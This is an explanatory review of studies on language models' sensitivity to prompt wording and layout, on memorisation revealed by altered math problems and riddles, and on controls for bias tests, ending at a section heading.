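In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested layout alone. They wrote rules for building prompts out of fields, each with a label (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon) and some text. The rules can change the separators, spacing, label capitalisation and list numbering, but not the wording. The prompts also contained one or more solved examples of the task, which were the same in every layout.

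For each of 53 tasks, the researchers chose ten layouts at random and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst, which they call the spread. The median spread was 7.5 points, but spreads reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. In a separate test of single edits, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% on the task of deciding whether a passage involved a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion.

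Ten layouts are a small sample, but testing hundreds in full would be expensive. The researchers' program, FormatSpread, therefore searches for the best layout without testing every one in full. It keeps a range of plausible accuracies for each layout, draws a value at random from each range, and tries the layout with the highest draw on another 20 questions. Layouts that do well get more trials, and poor ones soon drop out. The program then searches for the worst layout in the same way. With 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, at an average cost of under $10 per task. LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17 and a maximum of 88.

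Sclar and colleagues found little sign that some layouts are simply better than others. When they changed a layout in two small steps, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the three accuracies were in random order. Layouts that suited one model often didn't suit another. If LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would reverse their order by at least as much. Comparing two models under a single layout may therefore partly measure which model the layout suits.

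### Rewording the request

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording of instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote about 5,000 paraphrases for 25 tasks, and people who checked them accepted 90% for one benchmark and 84% for another. For 14 more tasks, the researchers used paraphrases that others had written by hand. The study covered 20 models and about 6.5 million test instances.

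Two instructions with the same meaning could produce very different rankings of the models. In 15 of the 25 tasks, at least two paraphrases produced rankings that put more pairs of models in opposite orders than in the same order. On one task, the model T0pp came first under one wording and ninth under another. Small edits could also have opposite effects on similar models. In requests for a word without a given letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. These are extreme cases. A task with 240 paraphrases has almost 29,000 pairs of paraphrases, so the pair with the largest difference doesn't show what a typical rewording does.

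In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) rewrote whole requests, because real users rarely write a general instruction and then fill in the details. GPT-4 drafted ten paraphrases of each request, and people corrected them. GPT-4 Turbo scored the tested model's replies against its own, with 50 meaning equally good. Across each original request and its ten paraphrases, Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 54.9 on the best wording, 9.4 on the worst and 29.2 overall.

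The worst wording was hard to predict because it differed from model to model. The models were also poor at identifying it. When the researchers showed Llama-2-70B-chat its best and worst wordings and asked which would produce the better response, it chose correctly 58.9% of the time. The three other models in this test did no better than chance.

Part of the gap between the best and worst scores may be noise. The gap grew from 16 points with two wordings to 34 with five and 45 with eleven, and the highest of eleven noisy scores will exceed the lowest even if wording has no effect. Sending the same wording eleven times and measuring the gap the same way would show how much of it is due to chance.

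Cao and colleagues also tried averaging the model's next-token probabilities over all 11 versions of a request, so that every version gets the same reply. With this method, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 31.4, far above its worst score without averaging but far below its best. Averaging also takes several times as much computation.

### A single character, and a medical test

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to mathematics. The gap between the scores with the best and worst characters was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B.

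The gap was widest for GPT-4o, which scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". But it was fairly steady with most characters. Its average was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points that would fall below 6 without the question mark. A question mark between examples might confuse a human reader too, because it looks like part of a question. Telling a model which character separated the examples helped, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2 points.

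*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested general models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and medical models, such as BioBERT, on multiple-choice medical questions. Some edits replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "fever" with "pyrexia", and others rearranged the sentences. Alkaeed concludes that the models usually handled synonyms and simple paraphrases but often failed when the sentence structure changed, and that medical models also had this problem. However, some of the edits may have changed the meaning. One example replaced "auscultation", listening to the body's sounds, with "stethoscope", the instrument used.

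Most of these models are now old, but newer ones are also affected, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in tests by Romanou and colleagues.

### A flaw in the models or in the scoring?

In one test by Mizrahi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 4% when asked which of two words was longer. Putting quotation marks around the words raised its score to 70%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the 4%. The marking script may have rejected most of the replies because of their format.

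Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity came from how the answers were marked. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and marked the answers to most of the benchmarks in two ways. The first way used conventional fixed rules. For multiple-choice questions, these rules compare the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers and ignore what it would write. The second way used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which read the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

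On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates was 0.28 with the fixed rules and 0.005 with the judge. The judge also made the ranking of models more consistent. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that every template puts the models in the same order.

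The fixed rules failed for some templates. With the worst one, they put Gemma-2's accuracy at 25%, which is what guessing among four options would yield. Four of the 12 templates number the options from 1 to 4 instead of lettering them from A to D. If the rules compared the probabilities of the four letters, they scored answers that those prompts didn't offer.

Better rules removed the problem on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. These rules recognise different ways of writing the same expression, and the rank correlation was 0.96 whether the rules or a judge marked the answers. Using a judge also cut the standard deviation for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.14 to 0.02, so the steadier results were not simply due to newer models. Sclar and colleagues also found that the marking method matters. When a reply had to begin with the exact answer, 24% of single layout edits changed accuracy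 by at least five points, compared with 11% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the options.

But Cao and colleagues also used a model as the judge and still found large gaps. One reason may be that their judge graded the quality of open-ended replies, where small differences count, while the judge used by Hua and colleagues only checked for a known answer. Another possible reason is that Hua's templates changed only the text around a question, while Cao's paraphrases rewrote the whole request. Hua's result therefore doesn't show that the gaps in Cao's study came from how the replies were graded.

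Whether a badly formatted answer counts as a failure also depends on whether a person or a program reads it. In one of Alkaeed's examples, a model has to return a diagnosis under the label "answer". After a change of vocabulary, it still gives the correct diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but labels it "My answer is". A doctor would understand this, but a program looking for the label "answer" would miss it. After a change of sentence structure, the model switches to pulmonary oedema, which is a failure in either case because the diagnosis is wrong.

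### How a stable average hides unstable answers

Hua and colleagues also asked three students to mark by hand one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, each asked under all 12 templates. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 73% of the questions, and its correctness varied with the template on the rest. The table shows four of the six benchmarks. GPQA is a set of very difficult science questions, and OpenbookQA is another multiple-choice test. The rank correlations are for the four open models, except on MATH, where they are for all seven.

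| Benchmark | Rank correlation, fixed rules | Rank correlation, judge | Questions on which correctness varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 14% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 20% |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 48% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 32% |

These percentages are rough because each benchmark had only 50 questions. Inconsistent marking may explain a few of the changes, but random sampling can't, because the models used greedy decoding.

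Hua and colleagues found that 73% of questions were either always right or always wrong across the 12 templates, and they take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That conclusion is too strong, although the other 27% overstates the effect of a single rewording, because a question counts as varying even if only one template changes the result. Their figures imply that, with two templates picked at random, the model would be right with one and wrong with the other on between 4% and 10% of questions. The lower figure assumes that only one template gives a different result on each varying question, and the upper figure follows from the agreement statistic they report.

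A model's average accuracy can stay steady while its individual answers change, because the gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and on 140 of them the model has an independent 50% chance of being right with each new template. With most templates, it will get between 60 and 80 of those questions right. The standard deviation of that number is √(140 × ½ × ½), or about 5.9, so the standard deviation of the accuracy is about 0.006. Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge closely match this example. Its correctness varied on 14% of the hand-marked questions, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.005.

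An average score that stays steady when prompts are reworded is good enough for comparing models on a benchmark. It is not good enough for a customer who asks a question once, in her own words, because the answers to individual questions may still change. PromptSensiScore would show those changes because it compares scores question by question.

Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) measured this kind of variation in four models. The interaction between the wording and the question accounted for 54% of the variability in individual results on average, and for more than 70% on some tasks. A single wording was rarely the best or the worst for every question, so a team can't solve the problem by finding one ideal prompt.

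Sadrieh's remedy is to change how models learn. When a model trains on several wordings of the same request, each wording produces slightly different adjustments to the model's weights. For 57% of the weights, at least two wordings produced adjustments in opposite directions. When training adjusted all the weights, resolving these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variation in individual results, with little loss of accuracy.

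### Which models are less sensitive?

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for changes that don't show up in the final answer. They masked different combinations of the words in multiple-choice questions and recorded v, the log-odds of the correct answer, for each combination. They then calculated the interaction among the words in any set S:

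I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |R|) × v(R)

The sum runs over every subset R of S, and v(R) is the output when only the words in R remain. For two words, this is the same formula as in the kettle example. The researchers then made a trivial change to the template, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS", and calculated the interactions again. For every interaction that was large under either template, they measured the relative change:

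|I − I′| / [½ (|I| + |I′|)]

This measure is 0 if the interaction stays the same and 2 if it disappears or changes sign. Across 50 open models, the average ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.27 is a large change. It is the average that would result if every interaction kept its sign and grew or shrank by a factor of about 4.5. In examples where the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the large interactions still changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

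Some of this instability may come from how interactions are calculated. Calculating an interaction among eight words means adding and subtracting 256 outputs. If a new template shifts each output slightly and independently, the interaction typically shifts 16 times as far as a single output. This may help explain why Qin and colleagues found that interactions among many words were the least stable.

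They identified four factors that went with lower sensitivity:

- **Fine-tuning:** models with further training on requests and good responses were less sensitive than the base models they came from.
- **Size:** larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series.
- **Architecture:** dense models, which use all their weights for every token, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them.
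- **Solved examples:** including examples in the prompt reduced sensitivity, and the first example usually helped most.

All four mainly stabilised interactions among small numbers of words.

Other studies did not find that larger models are steadier. Su and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B was no steadier than the 8B version, and on a test of common sense its gap between characters was 40 points, against 29 for the smaller model. Cao and colleagues found that the standard deviation across wordings rose from 13.3 for Llama-2-7B-chat to 15.6 for the 70B version. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement, because Qin's measure is relative and these are not. As a share of the average score, the standard deviation in Cao's results fell from 68% to 53%.

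### Why prompts with the same meaning diverge

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. Each layer of a model turns the prompt into a new list of numbers, called a hidden state. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning at some layer, and let P(y | h) be the probability that the model then gives to the token y. If the two states are close together, a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance, gives

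log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, or how quickly the log-probability changes with h₀. A standard result, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, then sets a limit on the size of the difference:

|g · (h₁ − h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The limit is small when the hidden states are very close or when the output barely changes with them. The two prompts must then give y almost the same probability.

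Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. An image classifier, by contrast, brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models don't group prompts by meaning in this way, so their probabilities can differ. Within each model family, models with a higher limit also tended to have a higher PromptSensiScore. Typing errors usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing and punctuation, and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu suggest this is because a misspelt word breaks into different tokens.

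They also copied the hidden state from one prompt into the model's run on the other, as in activation patching. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log-probability of the correct answer originally differed between the two prompts by an average of 2.49, a factor of about 12 in probability. Copying the state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, and copying it three-quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about two. This confirms that the hidden states carry the effect of the wording. It does little to support this explanation over others, though, because a prompt can affect the answer only through the model's internal states.

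The limit is the largest possible difference, and the actual difference may be smaller. If the gap between two hidden states is at right angles to the gradient, the approximation predicts no change in the answer, however wide the gap. The hidden states also have to differ somewhat, because a model needs information about a prompt's wording and layout to reply in the requested format.

The growing distances are also hard to interpret. The approximation is reliable only over short distances, and 70 may not be short. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every list of numbers to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2, but the distances for the language models are clearly on another scale. If the hidden states get longer from layer to layer, the distance between them will grow even if their directions don't become less similar.

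The account also doesn't explain particular cases, such as why removing two colons raises accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%, or why "lacks" helps one Flan-T5 model and hurts another. To predict such effects, researchers would need to know which direction an edit moves the hidden state and why training made the answer depend on that direction.

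## Answers that stay the same when the question has changed

Suppose a tester changes "20 days ago" to "40 days ago" in the refund question. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, so the right answer is now "no", but the model still answers "yes". The flip rate is zero, just as it would be if the model had rightly ignored a typing error. An unchanged output shows robustness if the edit doesn't affect the right answer, but otherwise it is a fault, called missing sensitivity here. A tester who looks only for instability will miss this fault and may even count it as a good result.

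Researchers use contrast sets, which contain edits that experts write by hand, to test whether a model fails to respond to meaningful changes in a question. They have also tested for this by deleting words, shuffling them, or altering problems that the model has probably seen before.

### Deleting words until almost nothing is left

Researchers usually use attribution methods to find the words with the highest scores. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) instead removed the words with the lowest scores. Their method, input reduction, gives each word a leave-one-out score, which measures how much the probability of the model's original answer drops without that word. The program deletes the lowest-scoring word, rescores the rest, and repeats this as long as the answer stays the same.

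One of the models answered questions about passages. In one passage, John Jacob Astor gives Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on his experiments in Colorado Springs. When the program reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The shortest versions the program found that kept the model's answer the same averaged 2.3 words.

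Crowd workers couldn't do the same, scoring 81 out of 100 on the full questions and 32 on the reduced ones. When they compared a reduced question with one that had the same number of words removed at random, they preferred each about half the time.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because training teaches a model to be confident about complete questions but not to become less confident when a question stops making sense. In a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, the first word removed was "Broncos". The passage described two teams that practised in different places, so a reader could no longer tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence barely changed. Further training to be uncertain about reduced questions raised their average length to 5.0 words without reducing accuracy on ordinary ones.

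The model still had the full passage and may have guessed from it, so the result doesn't show that it answered the original question because of the word "did". The program searches for deletions that leave the answer unchanged, so it can't show how a model responds to typical deletions. Fragments like "did" are also very unlike the questions the model learned from.

### Shuffling the words

*Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) put the words of the input in random order and tested BERT-based classifiers on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Between 75% and 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same. Pham and colleagues attribute this to cues that survive shuffling, such as words of praise in a review or similarity between the words of two sentences.

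Whether an unchanged answer is a fault depends on the task. A shuffled review full of praise is probably still favourable, so "positive" is a reasonable answer. But if someone shuffles "the dog bit the man", a reader can no longer tell who bit whom, so a model should not remain certain. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) gives three possible reasons why shuffling often changes little: the tasks may not require word order, the models may not rely on it, or the shuffled text may keep enough of it. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) reports that the effect varies by task. Scrambling has little effect when a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, but it has a clear effect on Winograd schemas, which test whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Some of the stability therefore came from tests that models could pass without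 using word order.

### New numbers in old problems

Large language models learn from internet text that may include the test questions and their answers. Changing a question is one way to find out whether a model can solve it or has only memorized the answer.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. Gemma-2-9B fell from 87% to 79.1% and o1-preview from 96% to 92.7%, although GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suggest that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

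Critics questioned the statistics. Mirzadeh's team treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, although a different 100 questions would have given a somewhat different score. They acknowledge that the drops are not significant under the assumptions of the ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, which treats both scores as estimates.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and fitted this formula to each one's results:

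log-odds of a correct answer = b + c × V + d × γ + u

V is 1 for an altered question and 0 for an original, γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, and u is a separate difficulty term for each of the 100 templates. Without the γ term, c was significant for only eight models. The altered questions contained larger numbers than the originals, and adding γ removed the effect for four of the eight. For the small model phi-2, the effect also disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the calculation, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues found only two models for which they had no explanation except patterns learned in training. But the test used only 100 original questions, so it could have missed small drops in the other models.

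### The five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that sound relevant but aren't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. This is an invariance test, because the added clause doesn't change the right answer. The researchers again attribute the mistake to the models following a familiar pattern, in which a number mentioned in passing has to be used in the calculation. Adding such clauses cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

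These scores are from 2024. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test on the original GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original questions weren't public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. Accuracy fell about as much as before. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added clause was irrelevant, and approved only 117 of the questions. It rejected, for example, a remark that the same bags held 8 kg each last season, because a reader might reasonably use that figure. On the 117 approved questions, accuracy fell by no more than two points, and none of the drops was significant.

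The drop disappeared because the questions were clearer, not because models had improved, since the test used a 2024 version of GPT-4o. However, a language model filtered the questions, and it may have removed the clauses that confuse language models. A second model used as a checker kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, but the drops still weren't significant. Ambiguity doesn't explain every error in the original study. For example, when o1-preview was asked what Liam should pay for school supplies now and told that prices were 10% lower last year, it took 10% off today's prices.

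### Edits that break the old method

Changing the numbers in a problem usually leaves the solution method intact, so a model that has memorised the method can still succeed. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore edited each of 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. The simple edit changed the answer but not the method, while the hard edit changed about as little text but made the old method fail.

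| Model | Original problems | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give presentations. The probability that the three sit in a row is 1/12. In the hard version, the first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third, which makes the answer 1/36. In one reply, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated this as requiring only that the three sit in a row, and answered 1/12. But it got the problem right in 10 of 20 attempts, and only 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

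Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. These percentages are rough because the samples are small. They also come from models from 2024 and early 2025, so they give little evidence of how newer models would do.

A model can follow an old method without having memorised it. When Huang and colleagues put each original problem and its solution in the prompt, the larger models solved many hard versions they had previously failed, but failed many they had previously solved. Most models gained less than five points overall.

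### Famous puzzles with one condition changed

Failures are more striking on altered versions of well-known puzzles, because these are often easier than the originals. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) contains 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles. Leading models solved nearly all the originals, but on the altered versions the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.7% and 58.4%, and GPT-4o scored 29.5%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded a puzzle whenever a model found a valid but unintended answer, so ambiguity should explain fewer of these errors.

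Newer models still have the problem, at least when they answer without extended reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and on versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

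The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, with Gemini 3.1 Pro dropping the least. The 100 human participants scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from inventing an unnecessary trick. The comparison with people is not quite even, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, while the models had probably seen many of them. Someone who knows the cowboy riddle well might also answer "the horse" without noticing "Monday".

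### Was the model reciting?

A model that solves a famous problem but fails an altered version may have been reciting the answer to the famous one, but the failure can also have other causes. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) states the assumption behind inferring recitation, which is that small edits make performance on memorised material collapse, whereas performance based on a learned skill declines gradually.

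Models may do worse on an altered problem simply because it is harder. Huang's hard edits were meant to increase the difficulty, and some of Mirzadeh's questions had larger numbers. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), twelve models solved two kinds of computing problem almost perfectly in textbook wording, but lost about 50 points when the problems were rewritten. The rewriting was meant to make the problems both harder and less familiar, so either change could explain the drop. A fairer test would compare the altered problems with new ones that are equally difficult.

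The altered problem may also be ambiguous, as many of the added clauses were. Even a clear statement can mislead if it ends with "How is this possible?", which implies there is a trick.

The model may also assume that the change is a misprint. Someone who knows the cowboy riddle might do the same with "Monday" and answer the question they think the writer meant. If a tester adds a note saying that the wording is correct and the answer improves, the model was able to solve the altered version. But the note also draws attention to the wording, so the model may have overlooked the change earlier rather than assumed a misprint. A reply that begins "Assuming you meant Friday" would be better evidence that it took the change for a misprint.

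Which wrong answer a model gives can help separate these explanations. In the refund question, the only wrong answer after the edit is the old one, so giving it reveals little. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so a model is unlikely to give the old one by chance. For 15 of the 18 models Huang tested, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard edits matched the original answer. A match doesn't prove recall, because a model that misreads the new condition as the old one can work out the old answer from scratch.

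*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) found a similar limit when it deleted or altered clues in puzzles about unfamiliar languages. Three frontier models sometimes gave answers that contradicted the changed clues, so they can't have derived those answers from the text. They may have memorized the published solutions or guessed from more familiar languages.

*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from logic puzzles so that several solutions became valid, then tested whether three small open models favoured the original one. It found no such preference, though it could have missed one smaller than about six percentage points. Nobody knows whether the models had seen the puzzles in training, so they may not have memorized the original solutions.

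Fascendini and colleagues did check what their models remembered, by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the higher its odds of solving the original (an odds ratio of 1.43) and the lower its odds of solving the altered version (0.76). Even if the altered versions were harder, that alone wouldn't explain why the odds moved in opposite directions. This is the best evidence here for recall, but it is still a correlation. The riddles that people copy most often may also be the ones whose wording most strongly suggests a trick. To separate the effect of recall from that of wording, researchers would have to control which riddles a model had seen, for example by training it on some newly written riddles and not on others.

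## Tracing a change in output to one factor

Researchers who test language models for bias often edit one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, they usually reason as follows:

1. The only thing that changed in the prompt was the patient's gender.
2. The model's answer changed by more than it would from one run to the next.
3. The model is therefore sensitive to gender.

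A tester can check whether the answer changed by more than chance by measuring sampling noise. It is harder to show that the patient's gender caused the change, because editing the gender in a text also changes its wording, and models often change their answers when only the wording changes. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that such a test needs a control perturbation, an edit of similar size that doesn't change the gender. When they added one to several published tests, most of the apparent effects could no longer be distinguished from the effect of the control.

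### Why a gender swap changes more than gender

Replacing "her" with "him" in the refund question changes the wording as well as the customer's gender. In causal inference, an intervention that changes several things at once is called a compound treatment.

The tester could also have changed "Mrs" to "Mr", chosen a new first name, or added "The customer is a man." If all of these affected the output equally, it wouldn't matter which one the tester picked. Statisticians call this condition treatment variation irrelevance. When the changes have different effects, "the effect of gender" has no single value, just as the effect of losing five kilograms on someone's health depends on whether they lost the weight through exercise or illness.

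Statisticians can deal with this by defining the intervention so precisely that the remaining variation doesn't matter, by trying many versions and checking that the effect is stable, or by looking for a meaningful average across versions. Yang and colleagues use a form of averaging. They test whether gender edits change the output more, on average, than edits that shouldn't matter.

### Swapping gender and rewording a sentence

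Their simplest example uses MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They kept 919 diagnosis questions in which gender was medically irrelevant, then swapped every gendered term. An 8-billion-weight version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. Next they left the gendered terms unchanged and had GPT-5.2 reword one sentence in each question. The model changed its answer to 14.1% of them. The difference, about 137 questions versus 130, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

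A 70-billion-weight version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04) of about 13 questions out of 919. Only this larger model showed any evidence of responding to gender in particular. Without the paraphrase as a control, the smaller model would have looked twice as sensitive to gender as the larger one.

In *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2023) had already used this approach to compare edits that changed the meaning of a sentence with synonym substitutions and mostly irrelevant additions. They steered the model towards text that one version of the prompt made more likely than the other, and recorded how strongly they had to steer it before the two continuations differed in meaning. Flan-T5, a small model, was quite sensitive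 to edits that barely changed the meaning.

### How to build the control

The method of Yang and colleagues has five steps:

1. The tester makes the targeted edit and calculates what share of the tokens it changed.
2. A language model paraphrases the original prompt, changing the same share of tokens but not the meaning.
3. The tester runs the model under test on the original, the targeted version and the paraphrase, and measures how far each edit moved the output, for example with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD).
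4. For each prompt i, the tester subtracts one distance from the other:

   Δᵢ = D(original, targeted) − D(original, paraphrase)

5. A paired t-test checks whether the average of these differences is further above zero than chance would explain.

Some prompts are close calls, so almost any edit will shift the model's answer. Comparing the two edits on the same prompt keeps this variation from obscuring the difference between them. The flip rate is a single number for the whole test and can't be compared prompt by prompt, so the researchers instead redraw the set of prompts at random 1,000 times and count how often the targeted edit still produces more flips than the other edit.

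The paraphrase has to change about as many tokens as the targeted edit, because larger rewordings cause more flips. When Llama 3.1 8B judged whether patients could manage at home, its flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%. A paraphrase much heavier than the targeted edit could hide a real effect, while a much lighter one could create a false effect. In one 58-token message from a patient whose arms hurt after sneezing, the gender swap and the matching paraphrase each changed one token. The paraphrase turned a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one.

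### MedPerturb with a control

*The MedPerturb Dataset* compared four models with 36 medical students. The researchers had Llama 3 8B edit descriptions of patients by swapping or removing the patient's gender, making the patient sound unsure, or adding colourful language such as "wow" and "really". The models and students then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed a resource such as a lab test.

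The researchers measured stability with mutual information, which is high when the answers to the original descriptions predict the answers to the edited ones. It was higher for the students than for the models in nearly every comparison, and the researchers concluded that gender and style influence models more than they influence clinicians.

Mutual information depends on how varied a model's answers are, as well as how stable they are. If a model says "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, its mutual information can't exceed 0.06 nats even if it never changes an answer, whereas a model that splits its answers evenly can reach 0.69. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended further resources, so their low scores may be partly due to one-sided answers rather than unstable ones.

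Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 100 of the descriptions with two Llama models. They compared each of four edits with a matched paraphrase, using three questions and five measures, which made 120 comparisons across the two models. Only five were significant after correcting for multiple tests, all for colourful language on the smaller model. Colourful language flipped that model's answer about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. None of the gender edits had a significant effect.

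Allowing only for random variation between runs would not have been enough. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed the answers by more than sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 did not differ significantly from the paraphrase. The 12 include the larger model's response to swapped gender on the question about managing at home, described earlier. Part of the drop from 14 to 2 may be because the two tests use different statistics and the comparison with a paraphrase is more demanding.

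Yang and colleagues tested no people, so their results don't refute the comparison with clinicians. Clinicians' responses may well change less than models' do when a patient's gender changes. But if models' responses change after any edit, the change after a gender edit may have little to do with gender. To find out, researchers would have to give the same paraphrases to clinicians and models.

### Two tests for racial bias

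DiscrimEval is a benchmark of decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request. It compares a 60-year-old white man with people who differ from him in gender, race or age. Yang and colleagues ran 70 of its scenarios with 14 such contrasts. On Llama 3.1 70B, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by an average of 1.00, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. The overall pattern resembled the one originally reported for Claude 2.0, but none of the 14 contrasts was significant when compared with the matched paraphrase on either Llama model. This reanalysis used different models, so it doesn't contradict the original finding about Claude.

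Q-Pain tests whether a model denies pain treatment more often to some groups than to others. It reported significant differences for GPT-2 Large in 7 of 28 comparisons between groups, and Asian men fared worst. Yang and colleagues found 5 significant differences, and Asian men again fared worst. In 4 of those 5 cases, a matched paraphrase also significantly changed the probability of denial.

Two shifts can both be significant but differ in size, so this alone doesn't show that race had no effect of its own. A second analysis therefore directly compared the shift for white men with those for Black and Asian men, on GPT-2 Large and two Qwen3 models. Compared with the matched paraphrase, no model was significantly more likely to deny treatment to the Black or Asian patients. The evidence of racial bias on this dataset is therefore weak, but 50 patient descriptions are too few to provide strong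 evidence against it.

### Can the method find a real effect?

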